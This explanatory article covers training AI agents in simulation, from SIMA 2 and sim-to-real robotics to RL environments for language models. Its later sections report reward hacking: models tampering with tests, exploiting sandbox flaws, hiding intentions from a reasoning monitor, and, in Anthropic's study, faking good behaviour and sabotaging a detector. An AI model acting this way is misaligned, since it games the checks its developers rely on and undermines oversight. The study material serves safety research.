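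The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task-setter also receives the agent's results so it can focus on the agent's weak skills, which makes the loop an automatic curriculum. Beforehand, the team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of videos.

The first trials took place in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. The agent initially succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. After several rounds of practice, it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

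When the task-setter chose the tasks, the agent learned to use ASKA's crafting menu, which it couldn't do at first. The team then gave it instructions by hand to see how far it could get through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. Within an hour it built a shelter, which neither SIMA 1 nor the original SIMA 2 had managed.

Finally, the team ran the loop in worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent practised in city scenes, mostly on finding objects, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most test tasks in natural landscapes, such as finding a red mushroom, though the agent had not practised there. The SIMA Team call this a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside a general world model.

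### One model family in every role

Gemini models chose the tasks, performed them and judged the results. An agent can still learn from a loop like this because judging a task is often easier than doing it. A model that can hardly steer a character to a campfire may have no trouble recognising on video that the character has arrived, so its judgments can help the agent improve.

How much the agent learned is hard to measure. The same kind of judge that supplied the reward also scored the fixed ASKA tasks and the Genie 3 tasks, so a higher score could mean that the agent had become better at the tasks or that it had learned what the judge rewards. The comparison with people is especially doubtful, because the agent had trained for many rounds on a scale that deducts points for unnecessary actions, and a human player who stopped to look around would lose points.

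Success in new landscapes shows that the agent hadn't just memorised the streets it practised in. It doesn't rule out bad habits that the reward model scored too highly, because the same model scored both settings and such a habit would earn points in each. KataGo's self-play had a related weakness, because both sides made the same mistakes.

The shelter in ASKA is better evidence because the game's own rules determine whether a player has the materials and whether the shelter gets built, so an agent can't succeed just by pleasing the judge. But the shelter is only one milestone, and a person gave the instructions. Genie 3 has no equivalent rules. Its world consists only of generated images, so if the mushroom turns into a rock as the agent approaches, there is no underlying record of which it was.

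Human raters could have provided an outside check. The SIMA Team had five raters judge each video for some tasks in the training games, and the same method would work on recordings from Genie 3. A stricter test, like the one used for Dreamer 4, would be to train the agent in a generated copy of an environment and then measure its performance in the original.

The task-setter proposes what Gemini considers achievable, so the agent gets harder tasks only if Gemini can think of them and recognise success. That may be enough to reach the level of a competent player in most games. A "Move 37 moment" would require the judge to give a high score to something that looked wrong to it at first. AlphaGo didn't have this problem because the rules of Go determined the winner.

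### What the training cost

Learning to play games made SIMA 2 worse at other things. The SIMA Team gave it three standard tests and compared the results with those of the Gemini model it started from:

| Test | After imitation training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME, a school competition) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond, expert-level questions) | −16.3% | −19.5% |
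| Code (LiveCodeBench, programming problems) | −4.0% | −8.4% |

The figures are relative, so a model that had scored 50 on the science test would now score about 40. The SIMA Team call the losses modest, and they are modest compared with those in similar projects, since training on physical actions alone can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation. The team mixed some of Gemini's general training data into the gameplay data to prevent this. Still, a fifth of the science score is a lot to lose for an agent that is supposed to become more general.

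If acting in virtual worlds taught a model to reason better in general, some of these scores should have gone up, and none did. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this. Most of the training data consisted of human key presses and mouse movements, which have little to do with algebra. The reinforcement learning that followed recovered part of the loss in mathematics but added to the losses in science and code. SIMA 2 is also built on a small model, chosen for its speed, and a larger one might retain both kinds of skill.

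## How well does training in simulation carry over to robots and cars?

Working with a real robot is a stricter test of simulated training than SIMA 2's test in Genie 3, because whether the robot succeeds doesn't depend on a reward model's judgment. Policies trained in simulation have beaten champion drone pilots on a real track. They have also solved a Rubik's Cube with a real robot hand, though only in a minority of attempts. In driving, self-play has produced some of the best scores on simulated tests, but the company with the strongest record on actual roads combines simulation with a great deal of real driving.

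### Physics simulators

A physics engine starts with the position and speed of every part of a robot. It calculates the forces from motors, gravity and contact, updates each part's position and speed for a fraction of a second later, and repeats. *Newton Physics*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, lists what an engine has to model, including rigid and soft bodies, friction, motors and sensors. MuJoCo is a long-established physics engine. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab connects a physics simulator to reinforcement learning and runs many environments in parallel on graphics chips (GPUs), as *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) describes.

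A GPU can run thousands of copies of a simulation at once because the copies all follow the same equations and differ only in their numbers, and GPUs are designed to do one calculation on thousands of numbers at the same time. Robot policies are also usually small networks, so the same GPU can compute the next action for every copy in one pass. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) reported in *MuJoCo Playground* that they trained robot policies in minutes on a single GPU.

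Newer engines are faster still. Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA built Newton, an open-source engine that the Linux Foundation (2025) took on in September 2025. NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* reports that the test version ran up to 152 times faster on walking and 313 times faster on handling objects than MJX, MuJoCo's earlier GPU version. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, includes a newer GPU version of MuJoCo (Çelebi, 2026). The added speed gives an agent more practice but doesn't make the physics more accurate.

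### How a simulator misleads a policy

Friction is a simple example of the sim-to-real gap. The highest speed at which a car can take a flat bend without sliding is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g r}$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, $g$ is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and $r$ is the radius of the bend. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the limit is about 50 km/h if $\mu$ is 1 and 42 km/h if it is 0.7. A policy that learned to take the bend at 50 in the simulator will slide off the more slippery road. Delay causes similar trouble. A drone flying at 100 km/h with a reaction time of 40 milliseconds travels 1.1 metres before it responds, so if the simulator leaves out the delay, the drone learns to turn too late.

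Engineers can measure such quantities, but never perfectly. Domain randomisation instead trains the policy on many slightly different versions of the simulator, in the hope that it will cope with reality as one more version. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used it for simulated cars:

1. They gave each uncertain quantity a range. Friction varied from 0.7 to 1.3, and the simulator multiplied each car's steering and acceleration commands by factors between 0.9 and 1.1.
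2. For each vehicle, the simulator drew values from these ranges and hid them from the policy.
3. The policy practised with all these vehicles, so it earned the most reward by driving in a way that worked for most of them.

A policy with a memory can work out from the first few moments how its particular vehicle behaves. Sisask and colleagues moved their policies to CARLA, a simulator with more complicated vehicle physics. Without the steering and acceleration factors, the cars steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress.

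Somebody still has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, they may leave out the real value, and if they are too wide, the task may be too hard to learn.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

In 2019, OpenAI automated that choice. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-fingered robot hand that turned the faces of a cube. Ordinary software worked out which turns would solve the puzzle, so the hand only had to carry them out.

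Training began in a single simulator set to measurements from the real robot. From then on, the program drew each quantity $\lambda_i$ evenly from a range with a lower and an upper end:

$$\lambda_i \sim U(\phi_i^L, \phi_i^H)$$

Every so often the program set one quantity to the top or bottom of its range, chose the others at random and recorded how well the policy did. If the average result was good enough, the program widened the range at that end, and if it was poor, the program narrowed it. This kept the simulators challenging for the policy throughout training. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the weight of the cube from 36 to 158 grams.

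The researchers compared this method with ranges chosen by hand on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to a series of requested positions. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time:

| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
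| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation than the policy it was directly compared with, but far worse on the robot. Simulation results were just as misleading for vision. A network trained on images without randomised lighting, colours and camera angles misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and by 129° in real camera images. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in real images.

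The Rubik's Cube policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. In ten real trials with a difficult scramble, the best version got at least halfway six times and finished twice. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway twice and never finished.

Akkaya and colleagues trained the policy only in simulation, but the simulator relied on measurements of the real robot hand. They sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, found that the fingers bent differently, and rebuilt the simulated joints to match the real ones.

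### Swift, the racing drone

Four years later, a drone called Swift relied much more on correcting the simulator. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes its races against three human champions on a track with seven gates. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its best race time was half a second faster than any of theirs. It lost eight of its ten lost races because it hit a gate or the other drone, and the other two because it was slower.

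Swift's control policy first practised for 50 minutes on one workstation, with 100 simulated drones flying in parallel. The researchers then flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds while an external camera system recorded exactly where it was. By comparing this record with the simulator's predictions, they obtained a correction for the drone's acceleration:

$$a = a_{\text{sim}}(s,c) + a_{\text{res}}(s,c)$$

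Here $s$ is the drone's state and $c$ the commanded thrust. The correction $a_{\text{res}}$ comes from the five most similar moments in the recorded flight. A separate statistical model reproduced the errors in Swift's estimate of its own position, which gets worse when its camera images blur. The policy then trained a little longer in the corrected simulator. A second round of corrections hardly improved the policy.

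Kaufmann and colleagues didn't randomise the drone's physics. In further tests, still in simulation, a randomised policy couldn't complete a single lap once they added realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, while Swift's method succeeded. They acknowledge that the comparison gave Swift an advantage, because it had real data the other policy lacked. When they gave the competing policies the same model of sensor errors, those policies improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

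The figure of 50 seconds understates how much real data the system used, because the original simulator already contained an aerodynamic model fitted to flights on that track and a battery model fitted to the drone's logs. The result is also narrow, since Swift can fail if the lighting changes and never learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can often do. Swift reacts in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots average 220, but the pilots' cameras deliver four times as many images per second.

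### Walking and handling objects

Walking robots now depend less on such special preparation. Zakka and colleagues transferred policies from simulation, without further training, to real four-legged and humanoid robots, a robot hand and a robot arm. *mjlab* (2026) presents another fast simulator and reports that students new to reinforcement learning used it in a Berkeley course to train their first walking policies in simulation.

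The clearest development of 2026 in handling objects is in the simulators. Çelebi reports that manufacturers are already adopting the simulator Newton 1.0 for assembly work, where parts press and slide against each other. This shows that industry wants such simulators, but a success rate on a real assembly line would be stronger evidence that the training carries over to robots.

Handling objects is harder partly because contact can turn a small error into complete failure. Suppose two fingers squeeze a 90-gram cube, which weighs 0.88 newtons, from opposite sides with a force $N$ of 1 newton each. Friction can support a weight of up to $2\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the fingers can hold 1.0 newton and the cube stays up, but if $\mu$ is 0.4, they can hold only 0.8 newtons and it falls. A walking robot that slips a little can often correct itself with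 the next step. Its designers also know the size and weight of its body, but they may not know those of the objects a robot hand has to hold.

A Rubik's Cube has 26 pieces that rub against one another, bend slightly and lock when a face is out of line. Akkaya and colleagues concluded that they could not simulate the cube accurately, and relied on randomisation instead. Soft materials are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but cloth can bend almost anywhere, so a simulator has to track many points and the forces between them. It must also model how the particular fabric stretches and folds.

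### Driving by self-play

A simulated road can leave out most of this physics, because cars are supposed to avoid contact. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's GIGAFLOW, a simulator that represents traffic as moving boxes on a map. It ran 38,400 worlds at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each, all controlled by one small neural network. Together they drove 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days. This cost less than $8,000 in total, or under $5 per million kilometres.

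Each agent had to reach its destination, with penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The program varied the size of these penalties, so some agents drove cautiously and a few would drive against traffic. A GIGAFLOW driver couldn't see which type of driver it was facing, so it had to be ready for any of them. This made it less likely to learn customs that only worked with copies of itself, as the Diplomacy agents had.

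Without training on human driving, the resulting policy beat the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks, two of which use scenes recorded on real roads. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes from one benchmark, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged five of them to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In a separate test, it averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents, but all the other drivers were copies of the same policy, set to drive safely, so that figure can't be compared with human crash rates. The researchers say their work took place entirely in simulation and largely left out the problem of seeing the road.

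Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. Their policies scored about 30 on a CARLA test on which GIGAFLOW scored 93. They had much less training and networks a tenth of the size, but some of the failures came from the simulator's rules. In training, a car lost points if it crossed a stop line at a red light. The line covered only the car's own lane, so some cars drove around it on the wrong side of the road.

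Other groups have added the missing camera input. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first trained a driver that receives exact positions, then trained a second network to imitate it from simple images of coloured boxes. To move to real camera data, they adapted only the part of the second network that processes images. *DriveZero* (2026), from the car maker Xiaomi, starts its simulated worlds from 922,703 recorded road scenes. A camera-based network then learns from the simulated driver. This network scored 95.3 on one benchmark, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. Xiaomi uses a self-play version for real-world deployment, although self-play added little on a benchmark whose other cars follow simple rules.

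These are still mostly benchmark results. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports that such policies have had limited use on real vehicles because they depend on the simulator. The policies often need an exact overhead view that no real car has, and their commands are suited to the simulated car's physics.

### Simulation at Waymo

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has far more evidence from real roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops. In the inner loop, the driving system practises in a simulator by reinforcement learning, and a separate AI "Critic" helps judge its driving. In the outer loop, the Critic looks for poor driving in records of real journeys. Waymo then creates better alternatives to that driving, trains the system on them, and tests the improved system in simulation before putting it on the road.

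Other vehicles in the simulator have to react to the simulated car. If Waymo only replayed a recording, a truck would keep to its original path even after the simulated car had braked. Waymo (2026) has adapted Genie 3 into a world model that produces both camera images and data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. The model can replay a real drive with the car making a different decision, or generate events that cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

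It is hard to know how closely these scenes match reality. The rival company Waabi gives its own simulator a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on whether a vehicle drives the same way in matched real and simulated tests. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), other companies don't publish similar measurements, though Waymo says its internal tests show the highest realism so far.

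Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. This doesn't show how much simulation contributed, because the cars also rely on maps, several kinds of sensor and a separate safety check on every planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, but also says there is "no substitute" for driving without a human in the car.

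### What successful transfers have in common

The hand and the drone each had one narrow task, and success was easy to recognise. Their builders could measure the physics that mattered most. Swift's builders did this so thoroughly that they didn't need to randomise the physics, while the OpenAI team used randomisation to make up for what they couldn't measure about the cube. GIGAFLOW needed the least real data, but it wasn't tested on a real road.

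Both robot projects used real data to correct the simulator, and the amount needed seems to depend on how much the surroundings vary. Swift needed less than a minute of extra flight data for one track under constant lighting. Waymo's cars encounter new streets, weather and drivers every day, and after 200 million miles the company still uses records of real journeys to find situations missing from its simulator.

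## Which simulated environments train today's leading language models?

As far as public documents show, today's leading language models practise mostly in working software. The sim-to-real gap is smaller there than it is for robots, because a container (a sealed-off set of files and programs) runs code much as an engineer's laptop does. Models also practise in imitation business applications, where the gap can be wide. Developers that let anyone download their models describe these environments in some detail, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosed far less.

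### One repair task, from prompt to update

An environment for a language model has a starting state, such as a set of files, and tools with which the model can change it. A task adds a prompt and a verifier. In an example from Barber and Denain, the model searches a copy of Airbnb's website for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city, and the verifier checks its answer. One copied application may hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds one. Developers prefer copies to live systems partly because, as Li and colleagues point out, nobody can rerun the real world and mistakes there are expensive.

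Suppose that a booking program mishandles 29 February. Training on this bug could go as follows:

1. A container starts up with the program's code as it was before anyone fixed the bug. The prompt describes the fault and doesn't mention the tests.
2. The model writes a command, for instance to search for the code that handles dates. The container runs it and returns the output, which the model reads before writing its next command. This goes on until the model declares that it has finished.
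3. The verifier runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the repair and should now pass. The second set passed before and should still pass, which catches a repair that breaks something else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
4. The model makes more attempts from the same starting point. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training with 16 attempts per task.

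If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization, each success gets a credit of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. In its simplest form, the update moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid \text{all earlier text})$$

where $A_i$ is the credit for attempt $i$ and $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote in it. Every token in a successful attempt becomes more likely, and every token in a failed one becomes less likely. The credit is the same throughout an attempt, so a success that began with ten minutes in the wrong file reinforces the detour too. Only the comparison of many attempts at many tasks separates the useful steps from the useless ones.

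### How developers produce the tasks

Writing such tasks by hand is slow, so developers now have models do much of the work. The most detailed recent account is *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in September 2026. DeepSeek starts from popular public code repositories and from work sessions of employees and partners. It keeps the sessions that were very complex or in which its model did badly. One agent checks that the project runs in a container, picks a starting point and decides what to test. A second sets up the container, writes the tests and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several other agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts for errors in the task and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent changes the task and the inspection starts again.

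DeepSeek also trains the model to write better tasks, rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and free of serious flaws. The company calls the model's task-writing ability "far from perfect". For office work, DeepSeek builds imitations of business software that accept the same inputs and return the same kinds of output as the real products. When employees report that the model has failed at something, the company recreates the situation so the model can practise it.

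DeepSeek attributes essentially all the improvement from this stage of training to more and better tasks, because the stage used no new learning algorithm. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, V4.1-Flash solves 74.2% of tasks and its predecessor, V4-Flash, solves 54.4%. But the benchmark results can't show whether DeepSeek is right, because the newer model also has a different architecture and nearly twice as many parameters.

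Other developers create several exercises from one bug. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes reversing a repair task so that the agent must write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code. For command-line work, MiniMax converts questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into containers with tests, then removes hints from the questions to make them harder. For financial tasks, an agent first runs real financial tools, and the pipeline then writes a question whose answer follows from what the tools returned, so the verifier has a reliable answer to compare with.

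A finished application is harder to check than a repaired function. MiniMax has a second agent start the application, click through it and judge how it works and looks against criteria written by experts. An application that doesn't start fails immediately. MiniMax uses these scores to select good examples for the model to imitate, and much of its office data also consists of examples produced by stronger models. An environment can therefore shape a model without that model doing any trial and error. According to Barber and Denain, companies that sell environments often can't tell whether their customers use them to produce examples or to train models by trial and error.

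Z.ai, another Chinese developer, writes in *GLM-5* (2026) that it built its coding environments from real bug reports paired with the code changes that fixed them. It also trained the model to make slides, using a verifier that checks the layout of the finished page. Alibaba's Qwen-AgentWorld is further from working software because a language model acts as the environment.

Nvidia's reports describe training one model in many environments at once. Nemotron 3 Ultra's training covered terminal use, office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, science, safety and ordinary conversation. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that mixing environments helps keep a model from getting worse at one task while it learns another. Nvidia trained that model on long software tasks separately, because attempts at them take much longer and would hold up the rest. In the newer *Nemotron 3.5 Super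 and Lightning* (2026), the training system sends each attempt to the verifier or reward model for its environment.

Some of these environments closely resemble the tests developers report scores on. Nvidia built one for financial research, with tools for searching company filings, to train the abilities that a particular finance benchmark measures. After such training, a better score on that benchmark is weaker evidence of general skill. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, raised a broader version of this worry in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He said that if superintelligence hasn't transformed the world by 2036, the reason may be that AI became extremely good at everything people put into an environment but never generalised beyond it. He thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already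 produces some generalisation.

*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which Nvidia trained the model in a single environment, a simulated server that offers it various software tools. Nvidia trained on 32 tasks at a time, with 16 attempts at each. The model's score on the 500 public tasks of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, rose from about 48 to 56.

Developers also vary the harness, the program that passes text between the model and its tools. Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were both trained with several harnesses, because a model trained with only one may rely on that harness's peculiarities. Robot researchers vary friction for much the same reason. Even so, DeepSeek's model solves between 65.5% and 74.2% of DeepSWE tasks, depending on the harness.

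### How many environments there are

The sizes of these collections are hard to compare because developers count different things. *Kimi K3*, the July 2026 report from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives the most exact figures. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an outside engineer's account of the report, repeats them exactly. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, and *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, give rounder numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a count for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

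| Model | Reported scale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 51,219,741 sandboxes started from 1,505,678 disk images, for training and testing together | *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Millions of sandboxes running at the same time | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | About 120,000 environments for coding agents | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* |
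| KAT-Coder-V2 | Tens of thousands of sandboxes running at the same time | *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* |
| GLM-5 | Over 10,000 software environments in nine programming languages | *GLM-5* |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 21 environment configurations and 1.2 million attempts | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |

A disk image is a saved starting state, and a sandbox is one running copy of it. Kimi K3's figures come to about 34 sandboxes per image, roughly what one would expect if the model tried each task a few dozen times. Nvidia's 21 configurations are closer to kinds of environment, and each can contain many tasks. So the gap between Nvidia's 21 and Xiaomi's 120,000 doesn't show that Xiaomi's model had more varied training.

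Researchers now also study how to run so many sandboxes. A sandbox spends up to about 98% of its time waiting for the model's next command, so Moonshot pauses it during the wait and resumes it in about a twentieth of a second.

Moonshot trained nine versions of Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning, one for each combination of three subject areas (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of effort, and then combined them into one model. This final model attempted the tasks itself and learned from how likely the relevant version would have been to write each token. DeepSeek did something similar with more than 40 teacher models. A finished model's abilities may therefore come from environments in which only its teachers trained.

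### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

The three companies publish long safety documents, called system cards or model cards, with little information about training environments. When OpenAI introduced its coding agent Codex in May 2025, it wrote that it had trained the underlying model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google mentions reinforcement learning with data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Anthropic gave more detail about one result of training in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model sometimes wrote code that worked only for the test cases, which Anthropic traced to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

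None of these three documents gives the number of environments, their makers or their share of the training computation, and research papers from the same companies don't either. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that data from AI systems' own activity in simulation may make up for a shortage of human data, but they are writing about AI in general and don't describe how Google trains Gemini. DeepMind built its game-playing agent SIMA 2 from a Gemini model, but this isn't evidence that Gemini itself learned from games.

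### Teams, but no documented societies

Some developers train several agents to work together. In DeepSeek's experiments, a lead agent can create teammates, give them jobs and exchange messages with them while they all edit the same files. The reward combines the quality of the result, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for time. The penalty depends on the longest chain of steps that had to run one after another. If two teammates work at the same time for ten minutes each and the lead then needs five minutes to combine their work, the penalty is based on 15 minutes rather than 25.

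On ProgramBench, where agents have to write whole programs, teams of agents produced a nearly perfect program within eight hours in 30% of attempts, compared with 20% for single agents. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary. A team can use more computation than a single agent in the same eight hours, which may explain part of its advantage. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a related system, Agent Swarm, which splits a complex task into parts and has agents work on them at the same time.

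These agents work in teams on a single assigned task. None of the developers' documents described here reports training a leading model in a large simulated society, where many agents would pursue their own interests and live with the consequences over a long period. DeepSeek's omission is some evidence that it hasn't done this, because the company describes its methods at length and would have had little reason to leave out something so striking. The omissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much weaker evidence, since these companies disclose almost nothing about their environments. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone has trained a model this way.

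### Buying and selling environments

A new industry supplies environments to AI companies that don't build all their own. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* names Mechanize and Prime Intellect among the start-ups that specialise in them. Older firms such as Mercor and Surge, which built their businesses on human-labelled data, have also entered the market. Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told TechCrunch that all the big labs build environments in-house but also look for outside suppliers. SemiAnalysis explains that labs outsource jobs such as copying websites because they take a lot of routine programming. Prime Intellect runs a public hub for environments and pays bounties to people who build them.

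Barber and Denain's interviewees gave them a rough price list:

- A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and an especially complex software task occasionally $20,000.
- A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack about $300,000.
- Exclusive rights raise the price four or five times.
- Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, the largest reported sum. At the usual prices, that would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Anthropic may not have spent that much, however, and computing costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

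Mechanize argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that cheap tasks are a false economy. It assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task in each training run, writing 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480. If a lab uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400, more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize has an interest in this conclusion, and the result depends heavily on the assumed price. At $3 per million tokens, the total for all five runs would be only $480. The general point still seems right, because a flawed task wastes computing and may also teach the model something bad.

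Buyers report that quality is the main obstacle to growth. One researcher told Barber and Denain that most people who copy websites make buggy copies that are useless for training. A founder said that finding experts to write tasks isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Automated production like DeepSeek's could take over part of this market, though DeepSeek uses inspectors because models also write faulty tasks.

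### How reward hacking starts

In the booking example, 4 of 16 attempts passed the tests. Suppose two of them repaired the program and the other two tampered with the tests. The verifier passes all four, so each gets a credit of +1.73. The 14 honest attempts have an average credit of −0.25 because 12 of them failed. The update therefore makes cheating more likely and honest work, on average, slightly less likely. Even if cheating is rare at first, training can reinforce it as long as it succeeds more often than honest work, which happens most easily on hard tasks.

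DeepSeek reports that this happened often while it trained V4.1-Flash. Some agents used recently published security flaws in their sandboxes, and others got answers from the service that supplied software packages. Agents also accidentally deleted essential system files. DeepSeek responded by restricting what each sandbox could reach and counting a crash as a failed attempt. When it later tested the finished model, it cut internet access and removed the code's history, but still saw the model looking for flaws to exploit.

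Moonshot designed its rewards assuming the model would cheat. For example, the model gets no reward for a web project if it fakes the result. Moonshot also does the scoring on a disposable copy of the finished sandbox, so that it can't disturb the original.

Developers can also look for cheating in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), after a model in training had learned to make the test program appear to succeed by ending it early. A second model that read the first one's reasoning was good at catching such tricks. But when the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but learned to hide its intentions. The reasoning is therefore more useful for finding faulty environments than for setting rewards.

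Barber and Denain's interviewees thought models had become better at not cheating over the previous year. But DeepSeek's experience suggests that a more capable agent also finds flaws its predecessors would have missed.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also learn other bad behavior. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Claude's training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

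The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to. It did worse on tests of quite different behaviour, such as whether it would cooperate with someone who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked it about its goals, half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. When they gave it work on the study's own code, which included writing a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Its detection tools were only 65% as effective as those of a model that hadn't learned to cheat.

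The researchers suspected that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so that rewarding it for cheating would encourage the other conduct too. They tested this by adding a line to the training prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This supports their explanation, since the same actions were rewarded and only the prompt's description of them had changed.

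Ordinary safety training, which rewarded the model for good answers in chat-style conversations, worked less well. The model then behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training on a wider range of situations was more effective, and so was preventing the cheating.

The experiment made cheating unusually easy because the researchers supplied the tricks and selected environments where those tricks worked. It shows that the spread can happen in real training environments, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training. Anthropic has begun using the changed prompt to train Claude, a method it calls inoculation prompting. The method limits the damage from undiscovered flaws, but a model that passes its tests by cheating still hasn't learned to repair the program.

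## Can language models improve by playing against themselves?

DeepSeek's agents write practice tasks for its models using human code and employees' work sessions. Other researchers have tried to do without such material by having a language model set itself problems and learn by solving them. This has raised average benchmark scores by roughly 3 to 13 points. In most experiments the gains came early and then shrank, and in one well-studied case further training left the model worse than at the start.

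### One model in two roles

Some projects have language models play ordinary games against themselves. SPIRAL, for example, uses zero-sum word games. More projects use a proposer and a solver. The proposer writes a problem, the solver attempts it several times, and both learn by reinforcement learning. The solver earns reward for correct answers and the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty. The program calculates difficulty from the solver's success rate, much as the learnability score does.

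Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model play both roles and used Python, the programming language, as the checker. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the proposer writes a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, and chooses the list 1, 2, 3 as input. Python runs the program and returns 12. This can become three kinds of exercise:

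- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 12.
- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output and has to find an input that fits. A list containing only the number 6 would also be right, because it gives 12 too.
- Induction: the solver sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and has to write the program. Python tests the result on further examples that the solver hasn't seen.

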